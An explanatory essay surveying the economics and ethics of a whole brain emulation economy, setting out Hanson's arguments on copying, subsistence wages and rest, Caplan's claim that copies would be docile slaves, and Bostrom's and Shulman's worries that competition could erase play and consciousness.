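# Competitive pressure on emulated workers to edit themselves to love work

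## What an emulation economy is and why an hour of rest costs money in it

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Earlier writers called such a mind an "upload". Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who has written about the idea since the 1990s, calls it an "em". To make one, technicians would scan a brain in fine spatial and chemical detail, fit a mathematical model to each type of cell, and join the models in the pattern the scan recorded. With artificial eyes, ears and hands, or a desk in a virtual office, the emulation could hold a conversation, learn a trade and do a job.

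*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which behaves like the original for the same underlying reasons, from a simulation, which only has to match the original's outputs. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could write in the diarist's style, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none. No human emulation exists, and no one has yet recorded every spike of every neuron in any organism's brain.

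An emulation economy is one in which emulations do most of the work, and its economics follow from the fact that they can be copied. Anyone with access to an emulation's saved state and a spare computer can start a second mind with the same memories, skills and character. The two then diverge as their experiences differ. All the copies descended from one original human make up a clan. A new copy needs no childhood or schooling. If one emulation is trained as a lawyer, a million copies of it are lawyers too, and the training cost per copy is a millionth of the total.

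People could also alter such minds. A work-loving edit is a deliberate change that makes a mind enjoy work more, need less rest or leisure, or accept lower pay. An emulation might choose the edit for itself, or an investor might make it a condition of paying for another copy. These three changes affect the price of a worker in different ways, and the strength of any pressure to edit depends on which of them is at issue.

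### How copying pulls pay down

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, considers an emulated contract lawyer. To use invented numbers, if the lawyer earns 5 units of money an hour and costs 2 units an hour in computer hardware, energy and cooling, a second copy would bring in 3 units an hour more than it costs. The copy could keep that surplus, the original could claim it, or an investor could lend the copy the price of its hardware and take the surplus as repayment. Whoever gets the money has a reason to make the copy, and the same reason applies to the third copy and the hundredth.

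Each new lawyer adds to the supply of legal work, so the fee drops from 5 to 4 and then to 3. Shulman (2010) points out in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that the copies also need computers to run on, so their makers bid up the rent of computing while wages fall. Copying stops being profitable when pay just covers the hardware, energy and other inputs needed to keep an emulation running. This is the subsistence wage. Hanson calls it "Malthusian", after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages sink to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output.

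Human populations have escaped that result for a couple of centuries, partly because people take so long to raise. Factories could make computers for new emulations far faster. Hanson (2012) said in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* that total output would rise steeply even as pay fell, because the number of workers would grow much faster than each worker's wage shrank.

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gave a fuller formula for the wage in each type of job. It has three parts:

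- the cost of renting and running the hardware;
- the cost of training one emulation for the job, divided by the number of trained copies;
- whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for that type of work.

The training term shrinks as the number of copies grows, and competition among clans reduces the last term, though not necessarily to zero. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to settle within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and 1,000 useful mental tweaks are available.

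In his 1994 paper, Hanson accepts that most people would refuse to be copied into a life at bare subsistence, but argues that this makes little difference. In an ordinary labour market, a person who will work for very little fills only one post, so the employer has to pay the next recruit more, whereas a person who can be copied can fill every post. If ninety-eight of a hundred equally skilled emulated lawyers will not make copies for less than 10 units an hour, but the other two will do so for 2.5, the fee will fall towards 2.5. The ninety-eight can hold to their price, but they will find few clients. There would be more lawyers than before, but many of the earlier ones would have lost their work, and a large fraction of those in practice might belong to a single clan.

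The argument requires more than one mind willing to be copied, since a lone volunteer could limit its own copies and charge what it liked. "A few" in Hanson's paper means enough that they cannot effectively conspire to keep wages high. His later book also assumes that enough emulations will copy themselves to fill new openings, and that they have not organised to avoid competing with one another; the conclusion depends on both assumptions. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes the book's statement of them in his review for Econlib (2016).

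Hanson describes two limits at which pay could stop falling. Pay would reach a "values limit" if almost no capable emulation thought further copies worth making at the going wage. It would reach a "subsistence limit" if a still poorer life would reduce a worker's output so much that the worker could not afford even that life. He thinks a values limit would not last long, because the emulations with the lowest price get copied most, and because lenders who foresaw this would look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". In his 2012 talk he imagined some emulations even declaring themselves open source, so that anyone could run them for the price of the hardware. Other emulations could then charge only for how much more able they were than the free ones.

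### The arithmetic of rest

The cost of keeping a worker alive through the night is a negligible share of a wage far above subsistence, but most of a wage near subsistence. An emulation occupies hardware whether it is drafting a contract or sleeping, daydreaming or playing cards, so its earnings from the hours it works have to pay for all the hours it runs. The break-even wage is the pay per hour worked that exactly covers this cost.

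These figures are illustrative, not a forecast. If hardware costs 1 unit per subjective hour (an hour as the emulation experiences it) and a day has 24 such hours, a mind that works *h* hours a day must earn 24/*h* units per hour worked to cover its hardware.

| Hours worked per day | Hours off work | Break-even wage | Break-even wage if off-duty hours cost a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 3 | 1.2 |
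| 12 | 12 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.02 |

Leaving aside the last column, a worker who puts in 20 hours can sell an hour of labour for 1.2 units and still pay its bills. That undercuts the 12-hour worker by 40%, and the 12-hour worker undercuts the 8-hour worker by a third. Few firms today could survive against a rival with labour costs 40% lower, and in this economy labour is the main thing minds have to sell. The returns to working longer diminish, however. Going from 8 hours to 9 lowers the break-even wage by 0.33 units, while going from 19 to 20 lowers it by only 0.06, and even a mind that never stopped working would need at least 1 unit an hour.

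Hanson gave io9 a more extreme version of the same calculation. A copy that works for eight hours and then ends needs a third as much hardware per hour of work as a copy that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen. He thought this saving was so large that most working emulations would be short-lived copies.

The table assumes that an hour's work is worth the same however long the day. If the 20-hour worker grew so tired that its hourly output fell below 60% of the 12-hour worker's, it would lose its advantage. Buyers care about the price of a finished contract, so Hanson counts wages per product rather than per hour. On his account, competition would eliminate spending on "frills" that add nothing to long-run productivity, and he lists leisure among the investments that an emulation's lineage might make. So rest would survive if it improved the work enough to cover its cost, but an emulation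 that rested merely for pleasure would be at a disadvantage.

Hanson treats the cost of running an emulation as roughly proportional to its speed, so a mind slowed to a tenth of its normal speed costs about a tenth as much per hour of clock time, and a paused mind costs little more than storage. The last column of the table assumes that a mind works at ordinary human speed and that operators can cut the cost of its off-duty time to a tenth. The 20-hour worker then undercuts the 12-hour worker by 7% instead of 40%, so an edit that shortens rest is worth much less.

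Pausing an emulation loses nothing if it is only waiting for an office to open, but does no good if it needs to recover, because no time passes for a paused mind. An emulation slowed to a tenth of its speed for 12 hours gets only 72 minutes of rest. When cost is proportional to speed, an hour of experienced rest costs the same at any speed. In a 2012 talk, Hanson suggested running leisure fast, so that a worker could take a whole day off and be back two minutes later. This would spare colleagues and clients the wait, but the hardware for the day off would cost the same.

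### What loving the work adds

Needing less rest lowers the break-even wage, whereas loving the work lowers the reservation wage, which is the lowest wage a worker will accept for a job. For a worker who lives on its pay, the reservation wage is the break-even wage plus whatever premium the worker demands for putting up with the job.

An emulation that works 12 hours a day on hardware costing 24 units a day breaks even at 2 units an hour. If it finds the work dull and wants another 0.5 an hour for the tedium, no one can hire it for less than 2.5. An edit that made the work pleasant would cut its price to 2, a drop of 20%. A second edit could turn pleasure into passion, and the emulation might then sincerely offer to work for 1.5. But it would earn only 18 units a day against its hardware bill of 24, and would soon run out of money unless its clan or a patron made up the difference. Once a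 worker wants no extra pay for tedium, loving the work more can make it cheaper only by changing how long it works or how much it gets done in an hour. If passion let the same emulation work 16 hours a day, its break-even wage would fall to 1.5 and it could afford to keep working at that rate. If it still worked 12 hours but enthusiasm raised its hourly output by a tenth, the cost of each unit of output would fall from 2 to about 1.8.

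The premium can also reach zero without any love of work. Hanson's lawyer agrees to a copy if she judges that the copy would find its life worth living, all things considered. Someone who dislikes drafting contracts but very much wants to exist, or who likes having more of herself around, may agree at a wage close to break-even. At this stage the market rewards willingness, and enjoying the job is only one source of it. The argument that competition would push minds to *love* their work therefore depends heavily on the claim that workers who love what they do work longer or better than workers who are merely willing.

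### Choosing people, choosing moments, editing minds

A workforce could come to love its work without anyone editing a mind. The simplest method is to choose whom to copy. Firms that scan humans for profit would look for the smartest, most conscientious and best-adapted workers, and they could be very selective with billions of people to choose from. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that the first generation would be highly productive people who are willing to work very hard and rest for little longer than they need to recover. Caplan suspects that selection would go further than Hanson allows. He asks on Econlib why employers would not mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. The two disagree about how appealing the result would be, but in both accounts some minds become common because their owners or backers copy them more,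 and each mind keeps the character it had as a human.

Employers could also choose which moments of a person to copy, since even people who are only moderately keen on their jobs work well at times. Shulman describes saving an emulation's state at regular intervals, finding the point at which it was most alert and productive, and starting a fresh copy from that point for each short task. When the copy finishes, the operator deletes it and gives the hardware to the next one. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour, because no copy runs long enough to get tired or bored. For longer jobs, the operator could let one copy learn the background and then take a new snapshot.

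Copying a worker for short jobs greatly reduces how much rest adds to the cost of an hour's work. Hanson's 2012 talk describes an emulated plumber who, as far as he can remember, works two hours a day. Each morning someone makes a thousand copies of him, and each copy does a two-hour job. All but one then end, and the survivor has the rest of the day off. At 1 unit per subjective hour, the copies use 2,000 units while they work, and the survivor uses 22 more while he relaxes. The break-even wage is therefore 1.011 units per hour worked, compared with 1.2 for the worker in the table who works 20 hours and rests for 4. The unedited plumber can thus undercut a mind edited to do almost nothing but work by about 16%.

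The method only works if a mind is willing to become one of the 999. Many people would refuse, though again a few willing clans would be enough. Whatever each copy learns on the job is also lost when the copy ends. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson puts the saving from such short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", at a factor of two or three, and weighs the lost learning against that saving. Some workers, such as managers or scientists, might have to carry their memories from one day to the next. Someone must pay to run them overnight, so an edit that shortened their nights would be worth the most.

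Editing is the hardest of these methods to carry out. An emulation is made by copying a brain cell by cell, without much understanding of how the whole works, just as a programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding it. Hanson therefore assumes that early emulations allow only a limited set of tweaks. His 1994 paper mentions cruder techniques, such as the equivalent of drugs or even torture, repeated from identical starting points until something works. He does not advocate them, and he suspects that human values are varied enough for employers to find what they want without them. Shulman expects more from experiments, in which researchers could alter the software to mimic drugs, surgery or genetic changes, try the alterations on copies, and delete the failures. He thinks most attempts would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but some might make it more productive.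 A single success would be enough, even though a medical treatment with those odds would be useless, because the owners could copy the edited mind as freely as any other.

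## Robin Hanson's case that markets would select willing workers with good lives

Hanson doubts that an emulation economy would need much editing. He argues that employers and lenders could fill it with willing workers by copying the right people, and that most of these workers would be glad to exist. He thinks they would be willing because copying changes which values are common. Whether their lives would also be good depends mainly on what comfort costs in virtual surroundings and who has the right to refuse a copy.

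### How copying would change values

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson considers why ordinary people are not already poor. If children tend to share their parents' values, people who want large families should become more common with each generation, until the population is as large as technology can support. He mentions the Hutterites, an American religious group whose families averaged nine children for a century. Yet most people in rich countries have few children and live far above subsistence. He argues that this is because selection takes many generations to change a population's values, and modern growth has lasted only about a dozen.

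A population of emulations could change much faster than a human one, because copying is quick and each copy starts with all of the original's values, whereas a child inherits only some and picks up others from friends and teachers. Suppose one of a thousand emulations is willing to make copies at the going wage, and the rest refuse. If the willing emulation and its copies double in number every month, after ten months there will be 1,024 of them, compared with 999 of the others.

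Lenders who sought out capable people willing to live on little would speed up the change in values, but Hanson expects it to slow once copies of the most extreme early volunteers fill the economy. After that, values could change only as fast as people's outlooks shift with age or adjust to hard circumstances. In this account, the workers who win out have unusual values, but ones that some human already held.

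Hanson expects selection to favour whatever values bring a lineage the highest long-term financial return, counting its spending on new copies, new skills and leisure as investments. Eagerness to make copies would therefore not be enough. An emulation that is reluctant to copy itself leaves a small lineage, while one that copies itself because it enjoys the company leaves a large but poor lineage that later shrinks. Leisure would last only if it earned back its cost.

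A footnote in the 1994 paper helps show why falling pay and changing values are separate forces. Hanson describes a standard economic model in which a person's satisfaction is roughly *L*^a × *C*^b, where *L* is hours of leisure, *C* is consumption, and *a* and *b* measure how much the person cares about each. If all consumption comes from wages, the person does best to spend a fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the day at leisure, whatever the wage. Someone who cares equally about both takes 12 hours off a day at any rate of pay.

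Applied to emulations, the model implies that a pay cut does not make this person work longer. With hardware at 1 unit an hour, the person cannot pay the bills once the wage drops below 2. A person who cares half as much about leisure as about consumption takes 8 hours off and can pay the bills until the wage drops below 1.5. Leisure shrinks because people who want a lot of it drop out of the market. A real worker facing eviction would presumably put in extra hours, so the model exaggerates the contrast between selection and individual adjustment, but it captures Hanson's view that selection matters more.

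Hanson expects selection to shape other values too. In a talk about his later book, he asks listeners to imagine taking a drug at a party that will erase the evening from memory. Some people would feel that they were about to die, and others that they would only forget a few hours. He predicts that emulations would see the end of a short-lived copy as forgetting, because that view helps them get along in a competitive world, but he doesn't claim that it is philosophically correct. In 1994 he wrote that the desire for children might be the hardest to change, even though raising a child would be a poor investment when adults can be copied.

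Hanson's hope that employers would not resort to drugs or torture depends on how much people already vary. He adds that belonging to a clan might increase this variety. He says identical twins who live together differ more than twins reared apart, so someone with a million copies might try even harder to be different. This support is thin because he gives no source for the comparison, and twins' efforts to differ from each other are weak evidence of how many people would accept bare subsistence. He also concedes that if harsh methods worked, someone would probably use them.

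### Work and comfort in *The Age of Em*

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulations to be workaholics who work perhaps 12 hours per subjective day. His wage forecast alone doesn't determine that figure, because it allows pay per hour worked to range from one to four times the hourly cost of hardware. A worker could cover a full day's costs in six hours at the top of that range, but would need all 24 at the bottom.

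In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson cites history as evidence that people can live with long hours. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week. He predicts similar hours, twelve a day or 72 over a six-day week, for workers whom investors have picked from billions of people.

Most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive clans, whose members would be about as elite as Olympic gold medallists, billionaires and heads of state are today. Hanson guesses what they would be like from research on which traits go with productivity. He concludes that emulations would tend to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, extraverted and calm. They would also tend to be married and religious, and to rise early. Most would have a subjective age of 50 or more, near the peak of their careers.

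The inference works best when employers can only choose among whole people. If married workers are more productive for whatever reason, an employer who copies the most productive workers will end up with married workers. But Hanson also assumes that 1,000 useful mental tweaks would become available. These could weaken the link between productivity and marriage, because an employer who found that marriage accompanied productivity without causing it could suppress the wish for a spouse and keep the productivity. In his talk about the book, he sets the problem aside by assuming that no one knows how to edit an emulation. His portrait of recognisably human workers is better supported under that assumption than if many tweaks were available.

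Hanson argues that these workers would live well, partly because virtual comfort takes very little computing. A worker on subsistence pay could have a beautiful body, a view of the sea and freedom from hunger, sickness and grime. In a passage of his book that Caplan quotes, Hanson adds that poverty would carry less shame because nearly everyone would be poor, and that automation would leave most people with work that was at least modestly challenging. Workers could also look forward to excellent entertainment and a comfortable retirement.

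Virtual scenery is cheap, but every hour a worker spends enjoying it uses an hour of expensive hardware. Intelligent company is expensive for the same reason. According to the book's summary, it is usually too costly to fill virtual worlds with intelligent characters solely for the workers' benefit. Retirees can live cheaply by running slowly, but Hanson expects the whole era to last only a year or two of clock time. A retiree slowed to ordinary human speed would therefore experience no more than a year or two before the next period, about which Hanson offers no assurances.

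Hanson also relies on the workers' own judgement of their lives. In his book, emulations usually have a right to suicide, and those who can veto copies of themselves feel more strongly that their existence is their own. They can refuse to be copied if they foresee a miserable life, or end a life they find unbearable. If few of the remaining minds regret existing, that supports Hanson's claim that being an emulation would seem good to most of them.

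In his review of Hanson's book, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described a far bleaker future in which drugs and surgery turn emulations into parts of an economic machine. Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em* that people greatly respect many workaholics, including Alexander, and don't think their lives have value only during their few hours off. This comparison supports Hanson if emulated jobs are as absorbing as Alexander's. They might be less absorbing, since a copied contract lawyer might spend all week on other people's leases without the choice of subject that a celebrated writer usually has.

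### Present-day leisure as a "dreamtime"

Hanson regards the amount of leisure that people in rich countries now enjoy as a temporary departure from adaptive behaviour, meaning behaviour that leads to more descendants. He calls the present period the "dreamtime". In his account, it took strong cultural pressure to turn foragers into farmers, with farmers' habits and values. Industry then made people rich, and because rich people feel that pressure less, they have been drifting back towards foragers' values, including a preference for leisure over work. He argues that people must eventually return to being "adaptive and poor", and that emulations would move in that direction.

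The claim is about which habits last, and it leaves open whether the lost leisure was worth having. Its evidence on working hours is also mixed. In a footnote to his 1994 paper, Hanson offers an explanation for why leisure has changed little over several centuries of growth. If leisure has changed little, wealth has not produced an unusual amount of it, but the long working weeks of the early nineteenth century suggest that it has.

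Foragers also complicate the argument. They lived close to subsistence, yet Hanson says in a footnote that they had a great deal of leisure in some seasons, because extra effort could bring in only so much food. People near subsistence can therefore keep some leisure when an extra hour of work yields little. For emulations, that would depend on how much a tired mind can still produce.

Hanson restated the comparison shortly before the fifteenth anniversary of his essay "This is the Dreamtime". He expects our distant descendants, like our distant ancestors, to live in more fragmented worlds than ours, with slower growth, incomes nearer subsistence and more adaptive behaviour. He connects this with what he now calls cultural drift, in which modern cultures change in ways that no longer help them survive. On the podcast The Trajectory, he warned that humanity is losing the capacity to adapt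 and that, unless it changes course drastically, a more adaptive successor will probably replace the present order. He writes on his blog that he is now a little more optimistic about solving cultural drift, provided that broadly human-level AI or emulations arrive before the present civilisation falls.

### Bryan Caplan's docile workers

Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, thinks careful selection undermines this view. Hanson reasons from how humans usually behave, but employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample, and Caplan expects them to pick the most robot-like people. In a ten-point summary of his view, Caplan calls it "silly" to discuss emulations' love lives and religion. Hanson described him as claiming that all emulations would be slaves without personality. Caplan (2016) replied that he meant a large majority would be "effectively slaves with little human personality".

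Caplan argues that most people would feel little sympathy for software, so the law would not protect it. Humans would decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up to. Law and morals aside, he says, only ignorance of what each worker can do would stop a selfish owner from enslaving them. In an example from his earlier rejoinder, an owner who threatened to execute everyone below the ninetieth percentile would have to kill nine workers in ten. Copying removes this ignorance, because the owner could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, record what they achieved, and hold every later copy to that standard. In another post, Caplan (2016) argues that docile workers would be more profitable because an owner does not have to spend anything on frightening a worker who obeys anyway.

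In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson agrees that competition would favour the most productive combination of person, tweaks, training and working habits. But he infers that the best guide to what such workers would be like is the most productive people alive today, and none of those he knows is at all like a robot. He found nothing in the dozens of productivity articles he used for *The Age of Em* to suggest that robot-like workers or tortured slaves do modern jobs best, and he asked Caplan for citations.

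Earlier in the exchange, Hanson had argued from research on motivating workers that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical labour. Caplan (2016) replied that this research mostly covers workers who are free to quit. Such workers would leave if threatened with pain, so the rarity of the practice does not show that it fails. His counterexample is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and quickly produced a bomb. Caplan is right about the limits of the research, but his example is a single case, with no comparison to show how fast the scientists would have worked without the fear. They were also the country's top scientists, and nothing in his account suggests that anyone chose them for docility. At most, the case is evidence that threats can motivate workers, and it gives no reason to expect workers without personalities.

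Hanson says that Caplan, when later asked for citations, pointed only to the literature on the economics of slavery. Hanson reviewed that literature in *The Future of Slavery* and found that owners relied on close control and pain for work such as rowing, mining and picking cotton. When a job needed judgement, care or creativity, they more often gave slaves some discretion and let them keep part of what they earned. Since Hanson expects most emulated jobs to be complex, he concludes that full control would usually be inefficient. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that the review was too quick and that some of its statements were wrong. The first passage Hansen discussed includes an estimate that slaves were about a tenth of the population of the American South, but the 1860 census counted roughly a third of the people in the slave states as enslaved. The error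 weakens Hanson's argument that slavery has been rare, but does not affect his point about complex work.

Hanson found no data from slave markets on docility itself, so he turned to personality research, which groups docility with passivity. Passive people tend to be more neurotic, and neurotic people are less productive in today's jobs. However, a correlation across the whole population barely limits an employer who can choose 1,000 people out of billions. Plenty of people are docile without being neurotic, and an employer who valued that combination could copy them.

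Caplan's premise that owners would have excellent information is also questionable. Peter McCluskey points out in a comment under Caplan's post that the premise holds only if tasks stay fairly uniform over long stretches of the emulations' time. At a thousand times human speed, which Hanson takes as typical, an emulation would experience nearly three years between a human owner's daily inspections. Owners could appoint emulated overseers, but the overseers would need judgement and discretion. So even Caplan's economy would probably contain some minds that are hard to describe as robot-like.

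Caplan and Hanson tried to measure how much of the book depends on this dispute. Caplan had said at least 90% of its details would be wrong if he was right that emulations would be docile slaves. After checking claims on five pages, he lowered his figure to 80%. Hanson set aside 4 of the 23 quotations Caplan had picked and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19. He attributed six of the 12 to Caplan's belief that emulations would be robot-like. For example, in *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan rejects a passage about how clans would comfort members after disturbing life events, because he expects emulations to be disturbed mainly by doing a bad job for their human creators.

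Hanson has the better case on personality. He can point to a large body of research on who does modern jobs well, and Caplan offers no study in which docility made skilled workers more productive. But some of Hanson's evidence concerns career success rather than output. In his reply to Alexander, he says that people who stick to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who attend to relationships and office politics. Skill at office politics may win a promotion without increasing what the firm produces, and an employer who chose copies by measured output would have no reason to pay for it. Hanson accepts that emulations might be somewhat more submissive and workaholic than today's workers, so the disagreement is about how far selection would push these traits.

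Caplan's objection is stronger against the claim that the workers would be treated well. Competition does not guarantee the veto over copying or the right to suicide, which are legal protections. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson replies that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the people scanned must either expect decent treatment or die against their will. That protects volunteers only as long as later owners honour those expectations. In his review of slavery, Hanson concedes that attitudes might change and that, if the law allowed slavery, copies of one enslaved emulation could fill a whole sector of the economy.

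Hanson's remaining defence is that slavery would bring owners little profit. An owner gains the difference between what a worker produces and what the worker costs to run, and at subsistence wages that difference is close to zero. An owner could still profit if coercion got more out of a worker than freedom did, for instance through longer hours without a matching loss of quality. Caplan thinks coercion would get more out of workers, even in complex work, while Hanson thinks it would damage motivation in most jobs. Caplan also doubts that emulations would be conscious, and he considers his scenario a great outcome if they are not, since humans would be rich and no one would suffer. If they are conscious, he expects their lives to be "hard, if not hellish".

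## Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's case that competition could remove what makes life good

Hanson and Caplan argue about which existing humans employers would copy. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) considers a later time, when engineers can take emulated minds apart and recombine the pieces. He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, which holds that we can trust evolution and technology to keep producing ever more intelligent, conscious and prosperous beings because they have done so until now.

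Bostrom objects that past success may have been luck. We cannot tell from the record, because nobody would have survived to study a record of failure. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, every thinking creature would still look back on an unbroken run of progress. He spends most of the paper on a second objection, that even a reliable trend can end when the conditions behind it change.

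Bostrom argues that if the minds that multiply fastest in future lack what people value, and nothing restrains competition among them, then what people value will dwindle or vanish. He thinks there is no strong reason to accept or reject the first condition, and he says he is not making a forecast. This makes his argument hard to refute, since a coherent possibility is enough to undermine confidence that what people value will survive. But showing that emulations would *probably* lose their capacity for play requires further evidence.

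### Outsourcing and drudgery

In the scenario Bostrom calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", some emulations make many copies of themselves, and researchers learn to isolate single faculties, such as arithmetic or language, and connect them to faculties from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and so earn more, which puts pressure on all of them to standardise. An emulation that can rent an excellent arithmetic module whenever it does its accounts no longer needs to run its own. It might then hire a language module to put its thoughts into words, and later an executive module to read its goals and manage its life. Some emulations would rather do these things themselves, as some people like to grow their own vegetables, but they would be less efficient, and the others would gradually outcompete them.

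The resulting economy could contain structures far cleverer than any human. But Bostrom points out that most people value corporations and states only for what they do for their members, and see nothing wrong in erasing computer code. If the economy contained only things larger than a mind, like corporations, or smaller than one, like modules, there might be nobody whose welfare mattered. He calls this "an uninhabited society". He fears great wealth with no conscious being to enjoy it, but has no objection to minds that run on silicon.

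The scenario depends on faculties being separable, and Bostrom concedes that they may not be. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module tailored to it, and both might need an executive module tailored to them. The most efficient bundle could then be about the size of a human mind. In a footnote, he refers to the economics of the firm, which started with Ronald Coase's 1937 paper on why companies do some work themselves instead of buying it. By the same reasoning, a mind would keep any faculty that cost more to hire and coordinate than to run. Bostrom replies only that human minds may be the best arrangement for human brains, and that software does not share the limits of brains. The scenario also requires that the modules and the larger structures lack consciousness, which depends partly on whether consciousness takes resources to maintain.

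The other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", leaves the workers conscious. Bostrom lists activities that people enjoy for their own sake, including humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship, parenting and sport. A taste for these things helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but it may not help an emulation. The fittest minds might do nothing except intense and repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Hanson expects automation to leave few such jobs. Even if he is right, absorbing work can displace friendship and games just as completely.

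*Superintelligence 18*, a post for an online reading group on a later book by Bostrom, includes Hanson's answer to people who recoil from such futures. He compares them to parents who are thinking of disowning a child, and says they should first look at the new era in detail as its typical residents would see it, and find out what those residents enjoy and take pride in. If they still want to disown their descendants, he cannot confidently say that they are wrong. This is sensible advice about a society of workaholics, but it does not help with the mindless outsourcers, because they have no point of view to consider.

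### Why present tastes might not last

To make these scenarios more plausible, Bostrom argues that human nature is in "evolutionary disequilibrium", meaning that our inherited tastes no longer fit our surroundings. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could. Few men do, because evolution gave people a desire for sex and a fondness for children, which stopped producing large families once people had contraception. Bostrom cites a 2001 twin study by K. M. Kirk in which university-educated women had 35% lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling, and Roman Catholic women had about 20% higher fitness than women of other religions. He expects people to evolve a direct desire for offspring or an aversion to birth control if technology and society stay as they are for long enough.

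So far this resembles Hanson's "dreamtime", and Bostrom draws on Hanson's 1994 paper for the economics. He adds that the number of emulations could grow faster than the resources available to them. Their number might double every few days or faster. At one doubling a week, a single emulation would have about 4.5 quadrillion copies after a year. Even a civilisation that expanded in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources at a rate that rose only with the square of the time elapsed, and exponential growth eventually overtakes that. A government that guaranteed every emulation a minimum income and let them copy themselves freely would therefore soon go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew.

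The fertility figures support the claim that people do not now maximise their descendants, but they do not show that play is a handicap. Bostrom acknowledges this, noting that people danced and joked long before contraception, when their tastes presumably fit their surroundings. Play must have had some use then, and it might still have one.

### Play as a costly signal

One explanation is that play is a way to show qualities that are hard to observe directly. Only a healthy peacock can grow a large, elaborate tail, so peahens that prefer such tails get healthy mates. Similarly, a person who can dance all night or keep a group laughing shows stamina or intelligence that a weaker rival could not easily fake. If emulations also needed to impress one another, they might keep humour and art, and perhaps even consciousness, because these would be reliable signs of ability.

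Bostrom accepts that this could happen but gives three reasons for doubt. First, much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, while emulations would reproduce by copying. Second, emulations might have easier ways to prove their worth. Banks already judge loan applicants by their account statements more than by their watches, and an auditor could inspect an emulation directly and certify its abilities. Third, a costly signal need not be worth having. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth. Emulations might likewise compete through waste or macho posturing, which would not preserve what makes life good.

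The reply about mates is incomplete, since Bostrom himself says that displays also advertise status, resources and the quality of one's allies, all of which would matter to emulations. The reply about auditing is stronger, because an employer can test a copy as thoroughly as it likes before hiring others from the same saved state. However, tests work best on skills that an examiner can define in advance. They may be less good at showing who would make a good partner in an unfamiliar venture, which people often judge by spending time together. Together, the replies are enough for Bostrom's argument, because they show that nobody should count on signalling to preserve play, but they do not show that play would disappear.

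### Extinction and a shrinking share

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for minds that keep consciousness and activities valued for their own sake. He distinguishes two ways they could lose to more efficient rivals. They could run out of resources and die out, or they could survive, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the population and its wealth keeps shrinking.

Some invented numbers show how different these outcomes are. Suppose the two groups begin with equal wealth, and the eudaemonic agents' wealth grows by 5% a year while that of their rivals, who spend nothing on play, grows by 6%. After a century the eudaemonic agents are about 130 times as rich as they were at the start, but their share of all wealth has fallen from 50% to 28%. After five centuries it is below 1%.

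Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the rivals use up matter and energy that could have supported good lives. But later in the paper he says that the aim is to maximise the total resources that eudaemonic agents hold, and he allows that rivals could do good on balance if they enlarged that total. Property-owning robots without consciousness might do that. A falling share is therefore a loss only when the rivals take something the eudaemonic agents would otherwise have had. Bostrom expects this to happen with resources that nobody yet owns, such as those of other star systems, because the more efficient group would get there first. His judgement also assumes that more good lives are better than fewer. A reader who cares only that some good lives continue has less reason to regret the lost share.

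Extinction is the worse outcome, and secure property rights would make it less likely, but Bostrom doubts that those rights would hold forever. Powerful rivals could steal what the eudaemonic agents owned, or persuade governments to pass laws against their interests. The agents' own tastes might also change over time. If more minds lost a love of play than gained one, the group would shrink even without theft.

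Even open war would not necessarily wipe out the eudaemonic agents. Bostrom notes that, unlike competing plants or animals, these minds could form alliances, and that mind-scanning might let them prove they would never break their word. Some eudaemonic agents could be on the winning side and become permanently safe. He thinks a singleton, meaning a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could protect them more efficiently.

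Bostrom also says that some eudaemonic agents might survive only by giving up or permanently suppressing their inclinations in order to compete. He expects whole societies to do something similar. A society that foresaw its own decline might cut back on play before any rival overtook it. Selection among minds would then give minds a reason to edit themselves, and the change could come much sooner than if it depended only on some minds being copied more than others.

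### Who would set the workers' mood

Bostrom leaves open whether the workers in the drudgery scenario suffer. He returned to the question ten years later in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014), where he considers a competitive economy in which capital owners invest in emulated workers. He asks whether maximally efficient work would be fun, and warns readers not to answer by imagining how they would feel if they had to work constantly and never saw their families again.

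Surveys of living people look like a better guide. Most people worldwide describe themselves as "quite happy" or "very happy", and the average answer is 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. When researchers ask how often people have recently felt good and bad moods, the balance of good over bad is about 0.52 on a scale from -1 to 1. Emulations might work harder than these people, which would presumably lower their scores, but they would also be free of illness, hunger and bad smells.

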